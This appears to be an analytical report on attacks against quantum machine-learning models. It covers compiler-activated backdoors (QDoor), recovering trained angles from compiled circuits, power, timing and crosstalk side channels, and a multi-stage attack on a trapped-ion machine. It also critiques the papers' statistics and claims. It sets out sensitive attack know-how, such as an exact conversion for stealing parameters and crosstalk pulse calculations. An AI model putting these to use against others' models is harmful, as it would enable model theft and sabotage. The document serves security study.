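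This sensitivity to the error budget is useful evidence that compilation causes the effect, because the budget would matter less if noise alone activated the backdoor. Comparing the downloaded circuit with a compiled circuit on a noisy machine can't separate the two causes. The downloaded circuit contains complex gates that the machines can't run directly, so the comparison changes both compilation and noise.

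A customer who keeps the default settings is probably safe. BQSKit's default budget is 10⁻⁸, 100,000 times smaller than the lowest budget in Melbourne's range. The developers describe all their synthesis algorithms as approximate, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Berkeley Quantum Synthesis Toolkit* says the differences are usually close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The search also measures error with a separate cost function, so a budget of 0.01 may not correspond exactly to a distance of 0.01, but this mismatch is unlikely to make up for a 100,000-fold difference.

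Customers therefore have to loosen the budget themselves, and they have less reason to do so on newer machines. At ibm_pittsburgh's median two-qubit error rate, cutting 32 gates to 16 raises the chance of a run without gate errors only from 95% to 98%. Customers still have a reason to loosen the budget for longer circuits. A supplier could also recommend a budget of 0.01 in the model's instructions, which would seem sensible on a noisy machine.

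Customers who follow this advice may not learn how much the compiled circuit differs from the original. BQSKit calculates an upper bound on the total error only if the user sets a threshold for it, and logs a warning if the bound exceeds the threshold. It also leaves the random seed unset by default, so compiling a model twice can give two different circuits. *QDoor* averages its results for general failure over the tied circuits, but a customer would normally run only one of them.

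### Real machines or noise models?

*QDoor* says that all its circuits ran on IBM's Melbourne and Cambridge machines, but the dates make live runs unlikely. According to IBM's *Retired cloud QPUs*, Cambridge closed on 31 October 2020 and Melbourne on 9 August 2021, about two years before the paper appeared. The release record for *Berkeley Quantum Synthesis Toolkit (BQSKit) v1* (Younis, Iancu and colleagues, 2021) is dated 20 April 2021, almost six months after Cambridge closed, so a live run there would have needed an earlier version of the compiler.

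The number of qubits is a weaker clue. *QDoor* describes Melbourne as a 14-qubit machine, which matches IBM's *FakeMelbourne*, a simulated version in Qiskit, but IBM's list of retired machines gives Melbourne 15 qubits. Qiskit also includes IBM's *FakeCambridge*, which simulates the 28-qubit Cambridge. According to IBM's *Fake Provider*, these simulations use noise models built from old snapshots of the machines.

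The experiments most likely used these noise models or similar ones, which makes the success rates less certain. Such models usually leave out crosstalk and changes during a run, and either could push triggered inputs with narrow margins back across the boundary. This doesn't undermine the central finding, because the original and compiled circuits differ whatever machine runs them.

### Later work

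*Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits*, published in June 2026, lists no replication of QDoor and no later attack that works the same way. The most similar attack is QNBAD, whose noise-triggered backdoor is also hidden in trained parameters. The survey adds that attacks through compilation may not carry over to other compilers, gate sets or machines, and that researchers have mostly tested them on classifiers.

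*HarmQ*, another recent paper, describes an attack that poisons the training data instead of relying on the compiler. It calls the access that QDoor needs unrealistic, because most customers use quantum models as closed cloud services. That objection is weaker for downloaded models, since the supplier built the circuit and needs no special access to it. Approximate synthesis has also become easier to use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory now offers BQSKit as a drop-in compiler for Qiskit, so a customer can apply it to a downloaded model without leaving IBM's software.

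## What do compiled circuits and control hardware reveal about a model?

A compiled circuit reveals almost everything the quantum part of a model does, because it lists every gate with its qubits and angle. The compiler merges some of the trained angles, so a thief can't always tell how the owner originally wrote the model, but can still copy its behaviour. The control electronics reveal less. In simulations, an attacker could use their power consumption to recover every pulse in small circuits, but none of the trained angles.

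Stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one. *The Quantum Imitation Game* (Ghosh and Ghosh) puts the price of IBM's machines at $1.60 per second. At that price, running the 80,000 circuits in the earlier example of a single training pass would cost about $94,000, assuming 2,952 shots per circuit and a 250 µs delay between shots.

### What merging hides

For the one-qubit classifier with an input of 50° and a trained angle of 20°, the compiler merges the two rotations into RY(70°) and outputs √X, RZ(250°), √X, RZ(180°). A provider who knows this pattern can subtract 180° from the first RZ angle to get 70°, the sum of the input and the trained angle, but can't determine either angle from this circuit alone.

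The provider can usually separate the encoding angle from the trained angle by examining more circuits. If the inputs are images, some pixels are almost always black and have an encoding angle of zero, so the merged angle on those qubits is the trained angle. The provider can also pose as a customer if the model belongs to a company that sells predictions, as *QuMoS* (2023) describes. It submits its own input, receives the compiled circuit to run, and puts the inverse of the encoding in front. If the encoding is RY(50°) and the merged gate is RY(70°), putting RY(−50°) in front leaves RY(20°), which is the trained part. This works even after merging because the provider doesn't need to find the encoding's gates.

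Some information about the trained angles is lost for good. Any sequence of rotations on one qubit amounts to a single rotation of the sphere, which three angles describe completely. One of the classifiers that Ghosh and Ghosh tested applies four trained rotations in a row: RX, RY, RX, RY. Suppose the angles are 30°, 40°, 50° and 60°. The compiler turns them into

RZ(11.5°), √X, RZ(297.4°), √X, RZ(110.9°).

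The angles 0°, 30.7°, 74.7° and 79.5° would give the same five gates, and so would infinitely many other sets of four. The provider therefore can't learn which set the owner trained, but it doesn't need to, because they all have the same effect on every input. The provider can also rewrite the block as RX(159.0°), RY(60.5°), RZ(87.1°), which uses three angles instead of four.

Two-qubit gates limit the merging, since rotations on either side of a CNOT generally can't be combined. These gates also show how the model connects its qubits. To recover those connections, a thief undoes the assignment to physical qubits and removes the SWAPs, which appear as groups of three CNOTs. Ghosh and Ghosh consider this part relatively easy.

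If the owner applies a classical layer to the measured scores, the circuit doesn't contain that layer, so a thief who wants the whole model would have to train a replacement.

### Searching for the angles

Ghosh and Ghosh assume that the provider receives the compiled circuit and can run the same compiler. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove the gates that encode the input.
2. Go through the rest qubit by qubit and match each pattern of gates against a look-up table. For example, √X, RZ, √X, RZ(540°) indicates an RY rotation. RZ(540°) has the same effect as RZ(180°), apart from an overall phase.
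3. Try angles between −180° and 180° in the original rotation gates, compile each guess, and keep the one whose compiled angles are closest to the victim's.

They tested this on simulated classifiers of MNIST digits with up to eight qubits. The abstract gives a mean error "of order 10⁻²", but the results range from 0.05 to 0.17 radians, or about 3° to 10°. This is the error in the compiled angles, not the original ones. Accuracy fell by at most 7.6% relative to the original model. For example, the two-qubit, two-layer model went from 69.47% to 67.22%.

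For the one-qubit classifier, the search took 51 seconds with steps of 0.1 radians and almost ten days with steps of 0.001 radians. For a four-qubit classifier, it took about four hours with one layer and nine days with four layers. For 16 layers, the paper gives a lower bound of 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months.

These times are hard to reconcile with the method. Trying every combination of three angles in steps of 0.1 takes about 250,000 guesses, and a step ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many. The reported time rose only 13-fold when the step shrank from 0.1 to 0.01, then almost 1,300-fold at the next reduction. The paper's formula for the running time, k^(2π/N) for k angles and step size N, gives about 10³⁰ guesses even for the coarsest search.

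More importantly, the search is unnecessary, because the three compiled RZ angles determine the rotation exactly and ordinary trigonometry converts it into RX, RY and RZ angles, as in the example above. A thief can do this separately for each block of rotations, so the work grows only in proportion to the circuit's length. The months a search would take therefore don't measure how well a model is protected.

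### Training a network to reverse the compiler

Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *AI-driven Reverse Engineering of QML Models*, replaced the search with a classical neural network. They compiled combinations of angles in steps of 0.1 and trained the network to predict the original angles from the compiled ones. They call the network an autoencoder because it compresses the angles into 16 numbers before expanding them again. The look-up table still identifies the gate types.

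This took about 66 minutes for a four-qubit classifier with one layer and 67 minutes with 16 layers. Nearly all of that time went into preparing the data and training the network, which a thief could then reuse on other circuits. Adding dummy gates to obscure a circuit therefore slowed this method much less than it slowed the search.

The table compares the two methods. Mean errors are in radians, and accuracy losses are relative to the original model.

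| Classifier | Trained angles | Search: mean error | Search: accuracy loss | Network: mean error | Network: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 qubit | 4 | 0.059 | About 0% | 0.306 | 10.8% |
| 2 qubits, 3 layers | 18 | 0.085 | 5.7% | 0.279 | 4.7% |
| 4 qubits, 3 layers | 24 | 0.118 | 6.3% | 0.377 | 3.7% |
| 8 qubits, 3 layers | 48 | 0.171 | 7.6% | 0.477 | 11.9% |

Across all ten classifiers, the network's mean error was between 0.12 and 0.64 radians, or 7° to 37°. Ghosh and Ghosh attribute the error to the complexity of compilation, but it probably also comes from the simpler fact that two sets of RX, RY and RZ angles within the range they used generally give the same rotation. The relation between original and compiled angles is therefore not one-to-one, although they describe it that way. In the example above, RX(−21.0°), RY(119.5°), RZ(−92.9°) would also give the same rotation.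 A network that minimises squared error will tend to predict angles between the two sets, and those angles are usually wrong.

Surprisingly, stolen models sometimes lost less accuracy with the network's angles than with the search's, even though the network's angles had much larger errors. This happened with the four-qubit model, for example. The mean error in the angles is evidently a poor guide to how well a stolen model works.

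The thief can also retrain the copy. After 30 more epochs (passes through the training data), the gap in accuracy shrank for most of the classifiers, and four copies beat their originals, which suggests the originals weren't fully trained. Without a comparison to a model trained for 30 epochs from random angles, it's unclear how much the stolen angles helped.

Both sets of experiments used noiseless simulators, which isn't a serious weakness because the thief reads a gate list, and hardware noise doesn't alter it. Recovering a model's parameters from compiled circuits was already practical with the exact conversion alone, but *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, credits the network with making it practical.

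A provider may not need the model's original form. Ghosh and Ghosh acknowledge that a provider that knows which physical qubit holds which input can remove the encoding, attach its own inputs and run the compiled model on the same machine. They argue that recovering the original makes the model easier to move to other hardware, train further, or strip of a watermark that identifies its owner. However, compilers also accept circuits that have already been compiled, so the provider could move the model without recovering the original, though some unnecessary SWAPs might remain. It could also keep training the RZ angles in the compiled circuit. Debus and colleagues note that an approximate copy is often good enough, and that stealing a model may require only reading the transpiler's output.

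### Who needs a side channel?

Side channels are useful to attackers who can't see the circuit, such as a technician who can reach the control electronics but not the job server, or another user of the machine. A provider that receives the circuit in plain form doesn't need a side channel because it can read the circuit directly.

*Exploration of Quantum Computer Power Side-Channels* (Xu, Erata and Szefer, 2023) studied the technician's case. Measuring the qubits during a run would destroy their states, but the control pulses are ordinary electrical signals, and an attacker can measure the power used to produce them. *Quantum Circuit Reconstruction from Power Side-Channel Attacks on Quantum Computer Controllers* (Erata, Xu and colleagues, 2024) developed the attack further.

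Both papers calculated the power traces from IBM's published pulse data instead of measuring them on hardware. They modeled the power on each control channel as the square of the pulse's amplitude and added the channels to get the total power. The circuits came from QASMBench, a standard collection of small test circuits, and had at most seven qubits.

| Signal | Access required | Victim circuits | Result |
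|---|---|---|---|
| Power on each control channel | A separate measurement for each channel | 32 benchmark circuits | Every gate with a pulse recovered, but no RZ angles |
| Total power over time | One measurement of the whole controller | 31 benchmark circuits, in up to 3,538 compiled versions | Best at picking the circuit from a known list, and the most resistant to noise |
| Duration of a shot | The times at which pulses start and stop | Same | Close to 100% correct on short lists without measurement error; much lower on long lists |

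All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the machine's pulses, which IBM published for the machines in these studies. Erata and colleagues say an attacker could work out unpublished pulses through experiments such as varying a pulse's frequency. Those experiments require pulse-level control, which IBM no longer offers customers, although an insider might get the data another way.

### Reconstructing a circuit from its power use

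An attacker who can measure each channel separately can recover a circuit's pulses fairly easily. On the IBM machines in the study, only X, √X and CNOT gates had pulses. CNOTs use additional control channels, so Xu and colleagues found the CNOT pulses first and removed them from the traces. X and √X pulses both last about 36 ns, but the X pulse has twice the amplitude, so it stays above a given power level for longer. This method recovered the pulses of every circuit, including a two-qubit neural network with 306 gates, 42 of them CNOTs.

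Erata and colleagues compared each stretch of the trace with every pulse that could have produced it. They recovered the right gates in all cases, even after adding random noise to the traces. This test was easier than an attack on real hardware would be, because the traces were generated from the same pulse data that the attack matched them to, and real electronics would add effects that this data doesn't contain.

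The total power is harder to decode because pulses on different qubits overlap. It is also a more realistic target, since one chip can now generate the pulses for many channels and its total power use is easier to measure. Erata and colleagues treat the decoding as an optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable records whether each possible gate starts at each moment, and each channel can carry at most one pulse at a time. A solver then looks for the set of gates whose combined power is closest to the measured trace. This can work because each qubit is calibrated separately, so the same gate has a slightly different pulse on each one. For a four-qubit adder, the solver finished in less than ten seconds, whereas a more general logic solver found no solution in an hour.

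These results come from machines with five or seven qubits. On a chip with 156 qubits, many more pulses would overlap, and the number of variables would grow with chip size and circuit length.

A 2026 experiment went on to match power traces as one step in a combined attack.

### Why the trained angles leave no trace

A virtual Z rotation only shifts the phase of later pulses, and the calculated power doesn't depend on phase. A pulse with amplitude A and phase φ has two components, A cos φ and A sin φ, so its power is

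(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

In the one-qubit classifier, RY(70°) and RY(120°) both compile to two √X pulses of the same shape, so their traces are identical even though one gives class A and the other class B. For this reason, Xu and colleagues found it impossible to recover the parameters of six variational circuits, though they could easily tell the circuits apart by their total power. The attacker gets the model's design but would have to train it again.

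Special angles are an exception, because an optimising compiler may use a single √X pulse for a quarter turn and no pulse for a rotation of zero. If a model encodes black pixels as zero and the compiler doesn't merge the encoding with other gates, the missing pulses could show which pixels of the input are black. They would rarely reveal trained angles, which seldom take such exact values.

The protection also depends on the hardware. On a machine that sets a rotation's angle through the strength or length of the pulse, the power trace would reveal the angle. Even with virtual Z rotations, the protection assumes that phase does not affect the controller's power use. The two components are separate signals, so the circuits that produce them might use slightly different amounts of power at different phases. Testing this would require measurements on a real controller.

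### Timing

Measuring timing takes less equipment than measuring power but reveals less. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see when the pulses of each shot began and ended, which is easy because there are pauses between shots. The attacker could then use the duration of a shot as a fingerprint for the circuit.

Identifying circuits by their duration worked well when the attacker had to choose between a few known circuits. Adding versions of the same circuits on different qubits made it much less accurate, because many of them took exactly the same time. Using total power over time stayed more accurate because it gives a series of values instead of one. Duration also does not depend on ordinary trained angles, since a rotation takes two √X pulses whatever its angle. For a QNN, it mainly indicates how many layers the model has.

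Someone who can see only a job's total duration has a harder task. On ibm_pittsburgh, ten extra two-qubit gates in sequence add 0.88 µs to a shot. Over 2,952 shots, they add 2.6 ms to a job in which the delays between shots take at least 740 ms. Small variations in how the service handles jobs could easily hide the difference.

### Reading a neighbour through crosstalk

Another user of the machine can measure their own qubits even without access to its electronics, so Nowmi and colleagues class crosstalk leaks as a black-box threat. The residual coupling that lets an attacker disturb a neighbouring qubit also lets that qubit disturb the attacker's.

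Suppose the coupling rotates the attacker's qubit about the z axis at 50 kHz whenever the victim's qubit is in state 1. The attacker applies RY(90°), waits for 10 µs, and applies RY(−90°). If the victim's qubit is in 0 during the wait, the two RY rotations cancel and the attacker reads 0. If it is in 1, the attacker's qubit makes half a turn about the z axis, and the attacker reads 1. Over many shots, if the victim's score is 0.34, 33% of the attacker's results would be 1.

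This attack requires the victim's qubit to stay in one state. While the model is running, the qubit's state keeps changing, and the attacker's qubit records only a mixture of those changes. The best time to attack is just after the victim's measurement, when the qubit stays in the state that the victim read, but the attacker's circuit would have to keep running after the victim's has finished. Tunable couplers weaken the signal, so the attacker would have to wait longer, and the attacker's qubit loses its phase during the wait.

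The experiment on the VTT Q50 machine showed that measurements can also leak information. These leaks mainly reveal a model's results. An attacker would also need the inputs to copy the model from them, whereas someone who can query the model directly has both.

Reading a neighbour in this way requires multi-tenancy. Without it, another user can only try to read what an imperfect reset leaves behind, which is at most one bit per qubit from the previous job's last shot.

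## What happened when the attacks were combined on real machines?

One team has tried a chain of attacks on a QNN, from identifying the circuit to disturbing its answers through crosstalk. The final stage ran on a real trapped-ion machine and didn't lower the model's accuracy. A cruder disturbance on a superconducting machine raised accuracy in two tests and lowered it in a third, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The earlier stages worked better, but mostly in simulation and with information that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

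The work comes from QML-ESA, the project that BSI started after SecQML. AQT, the maker of IBEX Q1, carried it out with the consultancy d-fine and the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. AQT's *New research project strengthens the security of quantum machine learning* (2025) set out a plan to use side channels to learn about a circuit, train an imitation of the model if necessary, and then design disturbances that change the model's output. *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (Brügmann and colleagues, July 2026) describes the resulting experiments and summarises parts of a longer project report.

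### The victim model

The model sorts images of simple symbols, such as a plus sign, into four classes. The team reduced each image from 256 pixels to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. This let the team use a circuit with four qubits, four layers and 96 trained parameters, compared with eight qubits, 32 layers and 1,536 parameters in the design it was based on.

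Each layer applies RZ, RY and RZ to every qubit, then four CNOTs. The angle of each rotation is wx + b, where x is one of the 16 input numbers and w and b are trained. There are 48 rotations, so each input number is used three times, once in an RY gate and twice in RZ gates. The model measures ⟨Z⟩ on all four qubits and picks the class with the highest score. On a noiseless simulator, it classified 88.5% of 1,000 training images and 87.5% of 200 test images correctly.

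### Identifying the circuit from its power use

The attacker first finds out how the circuit is built. Brügmann and colleagues had no power measurements from AQT's machine, so they simulated them. In their simulation, a single-qubit rotation is a 10 µs pulse, and a two-qubit gate is a 200 µs pulse about ten times as high for the same angle. RZ gates are virtual, so they produce no pulse.

The researchers compared the victim's trace with those of 24 candidate circuits, which had four or eight qubits, two to eight layers, and one of three CNOT patterns. Only three candidates took exactly as long as the victim, all with four qubits and four layers. The correct candidate's trace differed from the victim's by 9.8 on the team's distance measure, and the other two differed by 119 and 132.

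Filtering by duration should probably have left six candidates, because the simulated gates run one after another and an eight-qubit circuit with two layers has the same number of rotations and CNOTs as a four-qubit circuit with four layers. The more important limitation is that the attacker's candidates included the victim's design. An attacker who had not thought of that design would still get a closest match, but it would be wrong.

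This simulation also leaks more than the IBM traces in earlier power studies, which did not reveal the trained angles. Here, pulse height is proportional to the rotation angle, so the trace reveals the angle of every RY gate. Brügmann and colleagues say the project report shows that an attacker can work out the weights and biases in RY gates, but generally not those in RZ gates. Whether AQT's real electronics leak this much depends on how closely their power use follows the simulated pulses.

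For superconducting machines, the team tested only a two-qubit circuit, using IBM's simulated pulses. They recovered its √X and CNOT gates from a separate noise-free trace for each channel, but their matching score barely distinguished some gates. On one qubit, √X scored 0 and X scored 0.0000058, so a little measurement noise could have caused one to be mistaken for the other.

### Measuring crosstalk between ions

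The clearest result on real hardware was a measurement of crosstalk on IBEX Q1. The team applied ten RY(90°) gates to each of ions 3, 5, 7 and 9 and measured the five ions beside them. Without crosstalk or other errors, those five would have read 0 in all 2,000 shots, but 151 shots contained at least one 1. Ions 4, 6 and 8, which each sit between two rotated ions, read 1 in 2.2% to 2.7% of shots. Ions 2 and 10, which each sit beside only one, read 1 in 0.3%.

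An attacker could use such readings as a side channel. The team repeated the experiment with nine different angles and compared each set of readings with the original. The 90° circuit matched best, and the next candidate's squared error was 19 times as large. The reported error for 180° is too small for the number of 1s the team counted, but this inconsistency doesn't affect the match.

A real QNN would be much harder to read this way. If each of its qubits had four RY gates of 1 radian, all rotating in the same direction, those gates would make an ion between two of the qubits read as 1 about three times in 2,000 shots. The machine allowed at most 2,000 shots per job.

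The same data show how far a stray pulse turns a neighbour. A qubit that starts in |0⟩ and turns by θ reads 1 with probability sin²(θ/2), so a share of 2.25% means a turn of 0.30 radians. Each of the two neighbours had turned by 10 × π/2 ≈ 15.7 radians. The crosstalk factor f, the turn on the neighbour divided by the turn that caused it, is therefore

f = 0.30/(2 × 15.7) ≈ 0.01.

The factor stayed between 0.006 and 0.016 for angles from 22.5° to 157.5°, which suggests that the small stray turns add up instead of cancelling. At 1.8° it reached values of up to 0.2, but these came from one or two stray readings. The team used 0.01 for every ion.

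### Finding inputs that fool the model

Next, the attacker looks for small changes to the input that make the model choose another class. Brügmann and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input numbers in the direction that increases the model's loss while keeping each number within a fixed distance ε of its original value. They raised ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

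The attack changed the predicted class of 840 of the 1,000 training images. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 92.4% to 1.07%, but the second figure covers only those 840 images, nine of which moved from a wrong class to the right one. Accuracy across all 1,000 images was about 10%, which is still a collapse and is consistent with how classical neural networks perform under the same attack.

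Crosstalk can't reproduce all of these changes, because only physical pulses disturb a neighbouring ion. The team wanted to imitate changes in the victim's RY gates, so they repeated the search and let it alter only the inputs to those gates. This search succeeded for 338 of the 885 images the model had classified correctly, compared with 791 in the unrestricted search.

The restricted changes alter the copy of an input number in the RY gate but not the two copies in the RZ gates. Changing the image can't produce this effect because it would alter all three copies, so filtering the images that a customer submits would not catch the attack.

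### Imitating the changes with crosstalk

To change an RY angle by Δθ, the attacker turns the ions on both sides of the target by

γ = Δθ/(2f).

For a shift of 0.3 radians, γ = 0.3/(2 × 0.01) = 15 radians, or almost two and a half full turns. A single pulse on IBEX Q1 can't turn an ion by more than π, so each neighbour needs four pulses of π and one of 2.43 radians. The ten pulses needed to shift one angle take about 0.12 ms, based on the pulse times from the power simulation, which is short compared with the machine's T2 of 163 ms.

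The whole attack needs many more pulses, because the model has 16 RY gates. The average ε among the 338 successful cases was 0.54. If the weight is 1 and every input is moved by that amount, each shift takes 27 radians on each neighbour, and the circuit needs 288 extra pulses, which anyone who looked at the schedule would notice.

The victim's qubits were on ions 3, 5, 7 and 9, so most of the attacker's ions had a victim qubit on either side. Turning ions 2 and 4 to shift ion 3 by 0.3 radians also shifts ion 5 by 0.15. To avoid this, Brügmann and colleagues suggest placing the victim's qubits on ions 2, 5, 8 and 11, so that each attacking ion has only one victim qubit beside it, although they note that nobody would normally choose such a layout. An attacker could also cancel the unwanted shifts. If the crosstalk is as regular as the formula assumes, turning ion 4 by 30 radians and ion 2 by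 −30 would shift ion 5 by 0.3 and leave ion 3 unchanged.

A more serious difficulty is the axis of the stray rotation. The share of 1s shows how far a qubit has turned from |0⟩, but not whether it turned about the x or y axis. The victim's virtual RZ gates complicate this further because they shift the phase only of pulses aimed at the victim's own ion, not of stray light from a pulse aimed at its neighbour. After an RZ(90°) on the victim, a stray RY would act on the model as a rotation about the x axis. Every RY gate in this model follows an RZ gate with its own angle, so the attacker would have to adjust the phase of each pulse, which the formula for γ doesn't account for.

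The calibration measured how pulses on ions 3, 5, 7 and 9 affected their neighbours, whereas the attack relies on the neighbours' pulses affecting those four ions. The two effects may be similar, but a slightly off-centre beam would make them differ.

### Results on the trapped-ion machine

The team picked 50 of the 338 images at random and ran three circuits for each on IBEX Q1: one with the original input, one with the adversarial input written directly into the circuit, and one with the original input and the attacker's rotations on neighbouring ions. The team calculated the standard errors in the table from these 50 images.

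| Circuit | Accuracy on the simulator | Accuracy on IBEX Q1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100% | 64% | 7 points |
| Adversarial input | 0% | 56% | 7 points |
| Original input with crosstalk | Not simulated | 68% | 7 points |

The simulator's scores are 100% and 0% because the team chose images that would produce those scores. On the real machine, the model classified 28 of the 50 adversarial inputs correctly, four fewer than the originals. Even a perfect imitation of these inputs would therefore have done little harm, so the attack was already failing without crosstalk. With crosstalk, the model classified two more images correctly than without it.

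Neither difference is statistically significant. If the runs are treated as independent, the change under crosstalk is +4 points with a standard error of about 9.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to a 23-point gain. The runs used the same images, which can make a comparison more sensitive, but not enough to make either difference significant here. Even if exactly four images changed between the original and adversarial runs, and all four became wrong, chance alone would make all four change in the same direction one time in eight.

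Brügmann and colleagues nevertheless call the imitation successful. Their argument uses the four scores instead of the predicted class. For each pair of conditions, they took the average absolute difference between the scores over all 50 images:

| Compared outputs | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Machine, adversarial and crosstalk | 0.1236 |
| Machine, original and crosstalk | 0.1270 |
| Machine, original and adversarial | 0.1452 |
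| Original input, machine and simulator | 0.3086 |

The crosstalk outputs were slightly closer to the adversarial outputs than to the original ones, which the team takes as a sign that the disturbance pushed the model in the intended direction. The gap is 0.0034, which is unlikely to be twice its standard error. That would require the gap to vary from image to image by no more than about 0.012, but the differences between the outputs are ten times that size.

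Other comparisons in the same data support the opposite conclusion. The attacker was aiming for the scores that the simulator gave the adversarial inputs. The machine's outputs differed from those scores by 0.2745 on average without crosstalk and by 0.2831 with it, so crosstalk moved the outputs slightly further from the target.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.127 came from the attacker's pulses, because two runs of an identical circuit would differ too. Shot noise alone would cause an average difference of up to 0.025 with 2,000 shots, and up to 0.11 with 100. Running the original circuits twice would have provided a baseline.

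The machine's own errors were much larger than anything the attacker added. Its scores for the original inputs differed from the simulator's by 0.31 on average. Errors in the circuit's 16 CNOTs don't fully explain this difference. At the machine's median two-qubit error of 1.57%, all 16 run without error about 78% of the time, and if the other runs gave random results, the average difference would be at most 0.22. An attack that adjusts angles by a few tenths of a radian, based on a noiseless simulation, is unlikely to have its intended effect on a machine whose results differ this much from the simulator's.

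The choice of images also makes the machine look worse than it is, because a small change could push any of them into another class, and ordinary noise can do the same. The project report describes broader tests of adversarial inputs. According to Brügmann and colleagues, inputs computed on a simulator kept part of their effect in those tests on both superconducting and trapped-ion machines, but caused misclassification less often.

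### The test on a superconducting machine

The team also tried the SWAP attack, in which one CNOT between distant qubits disturbs another circuit, on IQM's 54-qubit Emerald. They put the model on qubits 18, 19, 26 and 27 and looked for the most disruptive CNOT. For each candidate, they applied a Hadamard gate to each of the model's four qubits, which should make all 16 outcomes equally common, and measured the trace distance between the results and that even distribution. Trace distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

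They fixed one end of the CNOT at qubit 1 or qubit 54 and moved the other end across the chip. The largest trace distances were 0.10, for qubits 1 and 42, and 0.15, for qubits 54 and 3. Some of that distance is due to chance. With 1,000 shots, even a perfect machine would show about 0.05 from shot noise, and picking the highest of dozens of results favours pairs that happened to have an unlucky run.

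They then classified 100 test images, 25 from each class, under four conditions:

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 4 points |
| CNOT from 1 to 42 | 87% | 3 points |
| CNOT from 54 to 3 | 88% | 3 points |
| Both CNOTs | 75% | 4 points |

Brügmann and colleagues warn against reading the first two disturbances as a real improvement. They suggest that the CNOTs happened to reduce certain errors on these particular images, and that using both changed the pattern of errors more. Chance is a simpler explanation. If the runs are treated as independent, the three changes from the undisturbed accuracy are between 0.8 and 1.6 standard errors. The gap between 88% and 75% is 2.4 standard errors, but it is the largest of six possible comparisons, and neither run is the undisturbed one. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 images per condition.

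### One circuit instead of two users

On IBEX Q1, running 50 images under three conditions took exactly 150 circuits, so each crosstalk circuit contained both the model's gates and the attacker's. The circuits used to search for disruptive CNOTs on Emerald also combined the CNOT with gates on the model's qubits. The experiments therefore tested whether gates on some qubits affect others on the same chip, but not whether a second customer could get those gates to run there at the right time.

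Putting the attacker's and victim's operations in one circuit gave the attacker perfect timing. IBEX Q1 runs its gates one after another, so a provider serving two customers at once would have to insert one customer's pulses between the other's. It would also have to give them alternating ions in the chain. The attacker is supposed to learn the timing from the power trace, but that trace was simulated. Even a real trace would help only if the provider's scheduler placed the attacker's pulses where the attacker wanted them.

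The team also switched off the compiler's optimisation, which could have merged the five pulses on each neighbour into one. Four half turns bring an ion back to where it started, so only the final 2.43 radians would have remained, and the shift on the victim would have shrunk from 0.3 radians to about 0.05. A real attacker would need a service that leaves native gates unchanged, as Amazon Braket can do for AQT machines.

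The largest assumption is that the attacker has the model's trained parameters by the time the later stages begin. Computing the adversarial inputs requires them, but identifying the circuit reveals only its structure. AQT's plan had allowed for an imitation model at this point, but Brügmann and colleagues gave the attacker the real one so that errors in an imitation wouldn't be confused with the effects of hardware noise. That is a reasonable way to study the last stage, but it doesn't test whether the first stage can supply what the later ones need.

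The attacker also has to know each input before the circuit runs, because the required rotations differ for each image. Someone who can read the compiled circuit could get both the inputs and the parameters from it, but a dishonest compiler or provider in that position could change the angles directly and wouldn't need crosstalk.

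## Does hardware noise protect a model or help its attacker?

Hardware noise gives a model little reliable protection. A theorem from 2020 guarantees that small malicious changes to the input won't alter a noisy classifier's predictions, but they wouldn't alter those predictions without the noise either. Noise on real machines changes which inputs fool a model, but it doesn't reliably help the owner. It also makes a model harder to copy through queries, but paying customers get the same noisy answers as the attacker.

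### The argument for protection

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, argue that depolarising noise protects a model against evasion, because it scrambles the attacker's small changes to the input along with everything else. They measure the size of a change by the trace distance between the encoded states,

τ = ½ Tr|σ − ρ|,

where σ and ρ are the density matrices of the original and altered inputs. The distance is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. No outcome's probability can differ between the two states by more than τ. In the one-qubit classifier, changing the input by an angle Δ gives τ = sin(Δ/2), so a distance of 0.1 is a change of about 11.5°.

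The bound follows in three steps for a measurement with two outcomes that are equally likely when the state is fully random:

1. If an outcome has probability y without noise, depolarising noise changes this to p/2 + (1−p)y.
2. Gates never increase the trace distance, so y differs by at most τ between the two inputs. The noisy probabilities therefore differ by at most (1−p)τ.
3. A noisy probability is never below p/2. Dividing the largest difference by the smallest probability shows that the ratio between the two noisy probabilities is at most 1 + 2(1−p)τ/p.

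With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the ratio is at most 1.2. Such limits come from differential privacy, which restricts how much one person's record can affect a published result.

The bound can certify a prediction. Suppose the noisy probability of class A is more than 1.2² = 1.44 times that of class B. The attacker can at most divide the first by 1.2 and multiply the second by 1.2, so class A stays ahead. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, class A needs a noisy probability of just over 59% for this guarantee.

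The ratio gets closer to 1 as p increases, so Du and colleagues conclude that more noise gives more robustness. They also claim an advantage over classical networks. The best classical certificate they know of depends on the network's sensitivity to its input, which is usually hard to calculate. Their certificate depends only on the noise, the size of the change and the dimension of the measurement. That dimension replaces the 2 in the formula and is at least the number of classes. For ten classes, the ratio in the example is at least 2, so the top class must be at least four times as likely as the runner-up.

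### The same guarantee without noise

A noisy probability of 59% at p = 0.5 corresponds to 68% without noise. In a noiseless classifier, however, any input with a class A probability above 60% is already safe against a change of τ = 0.1, because that probability can fall by at most τ.

| Noise p | Largest ratio for τ = 0.1 | Noiseless probability needed for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 93% |
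| 0.5 | 1.2 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 61% |
| None, using the direct argument | Not needed | 60% |

More noise lets the certificate cover more inputs only because the ratio argument is so weak when there is little noise. The ratio argument never does better than the direct argument, which also works for any circuit. The claimed advantage over classical networks therefore doesn't depend on noise either. An owner who can't avoid the noise would still do better with the direct argument, which at p = 0.5 requires a noisy probability of 55% instead of the ratio argument's 59%.

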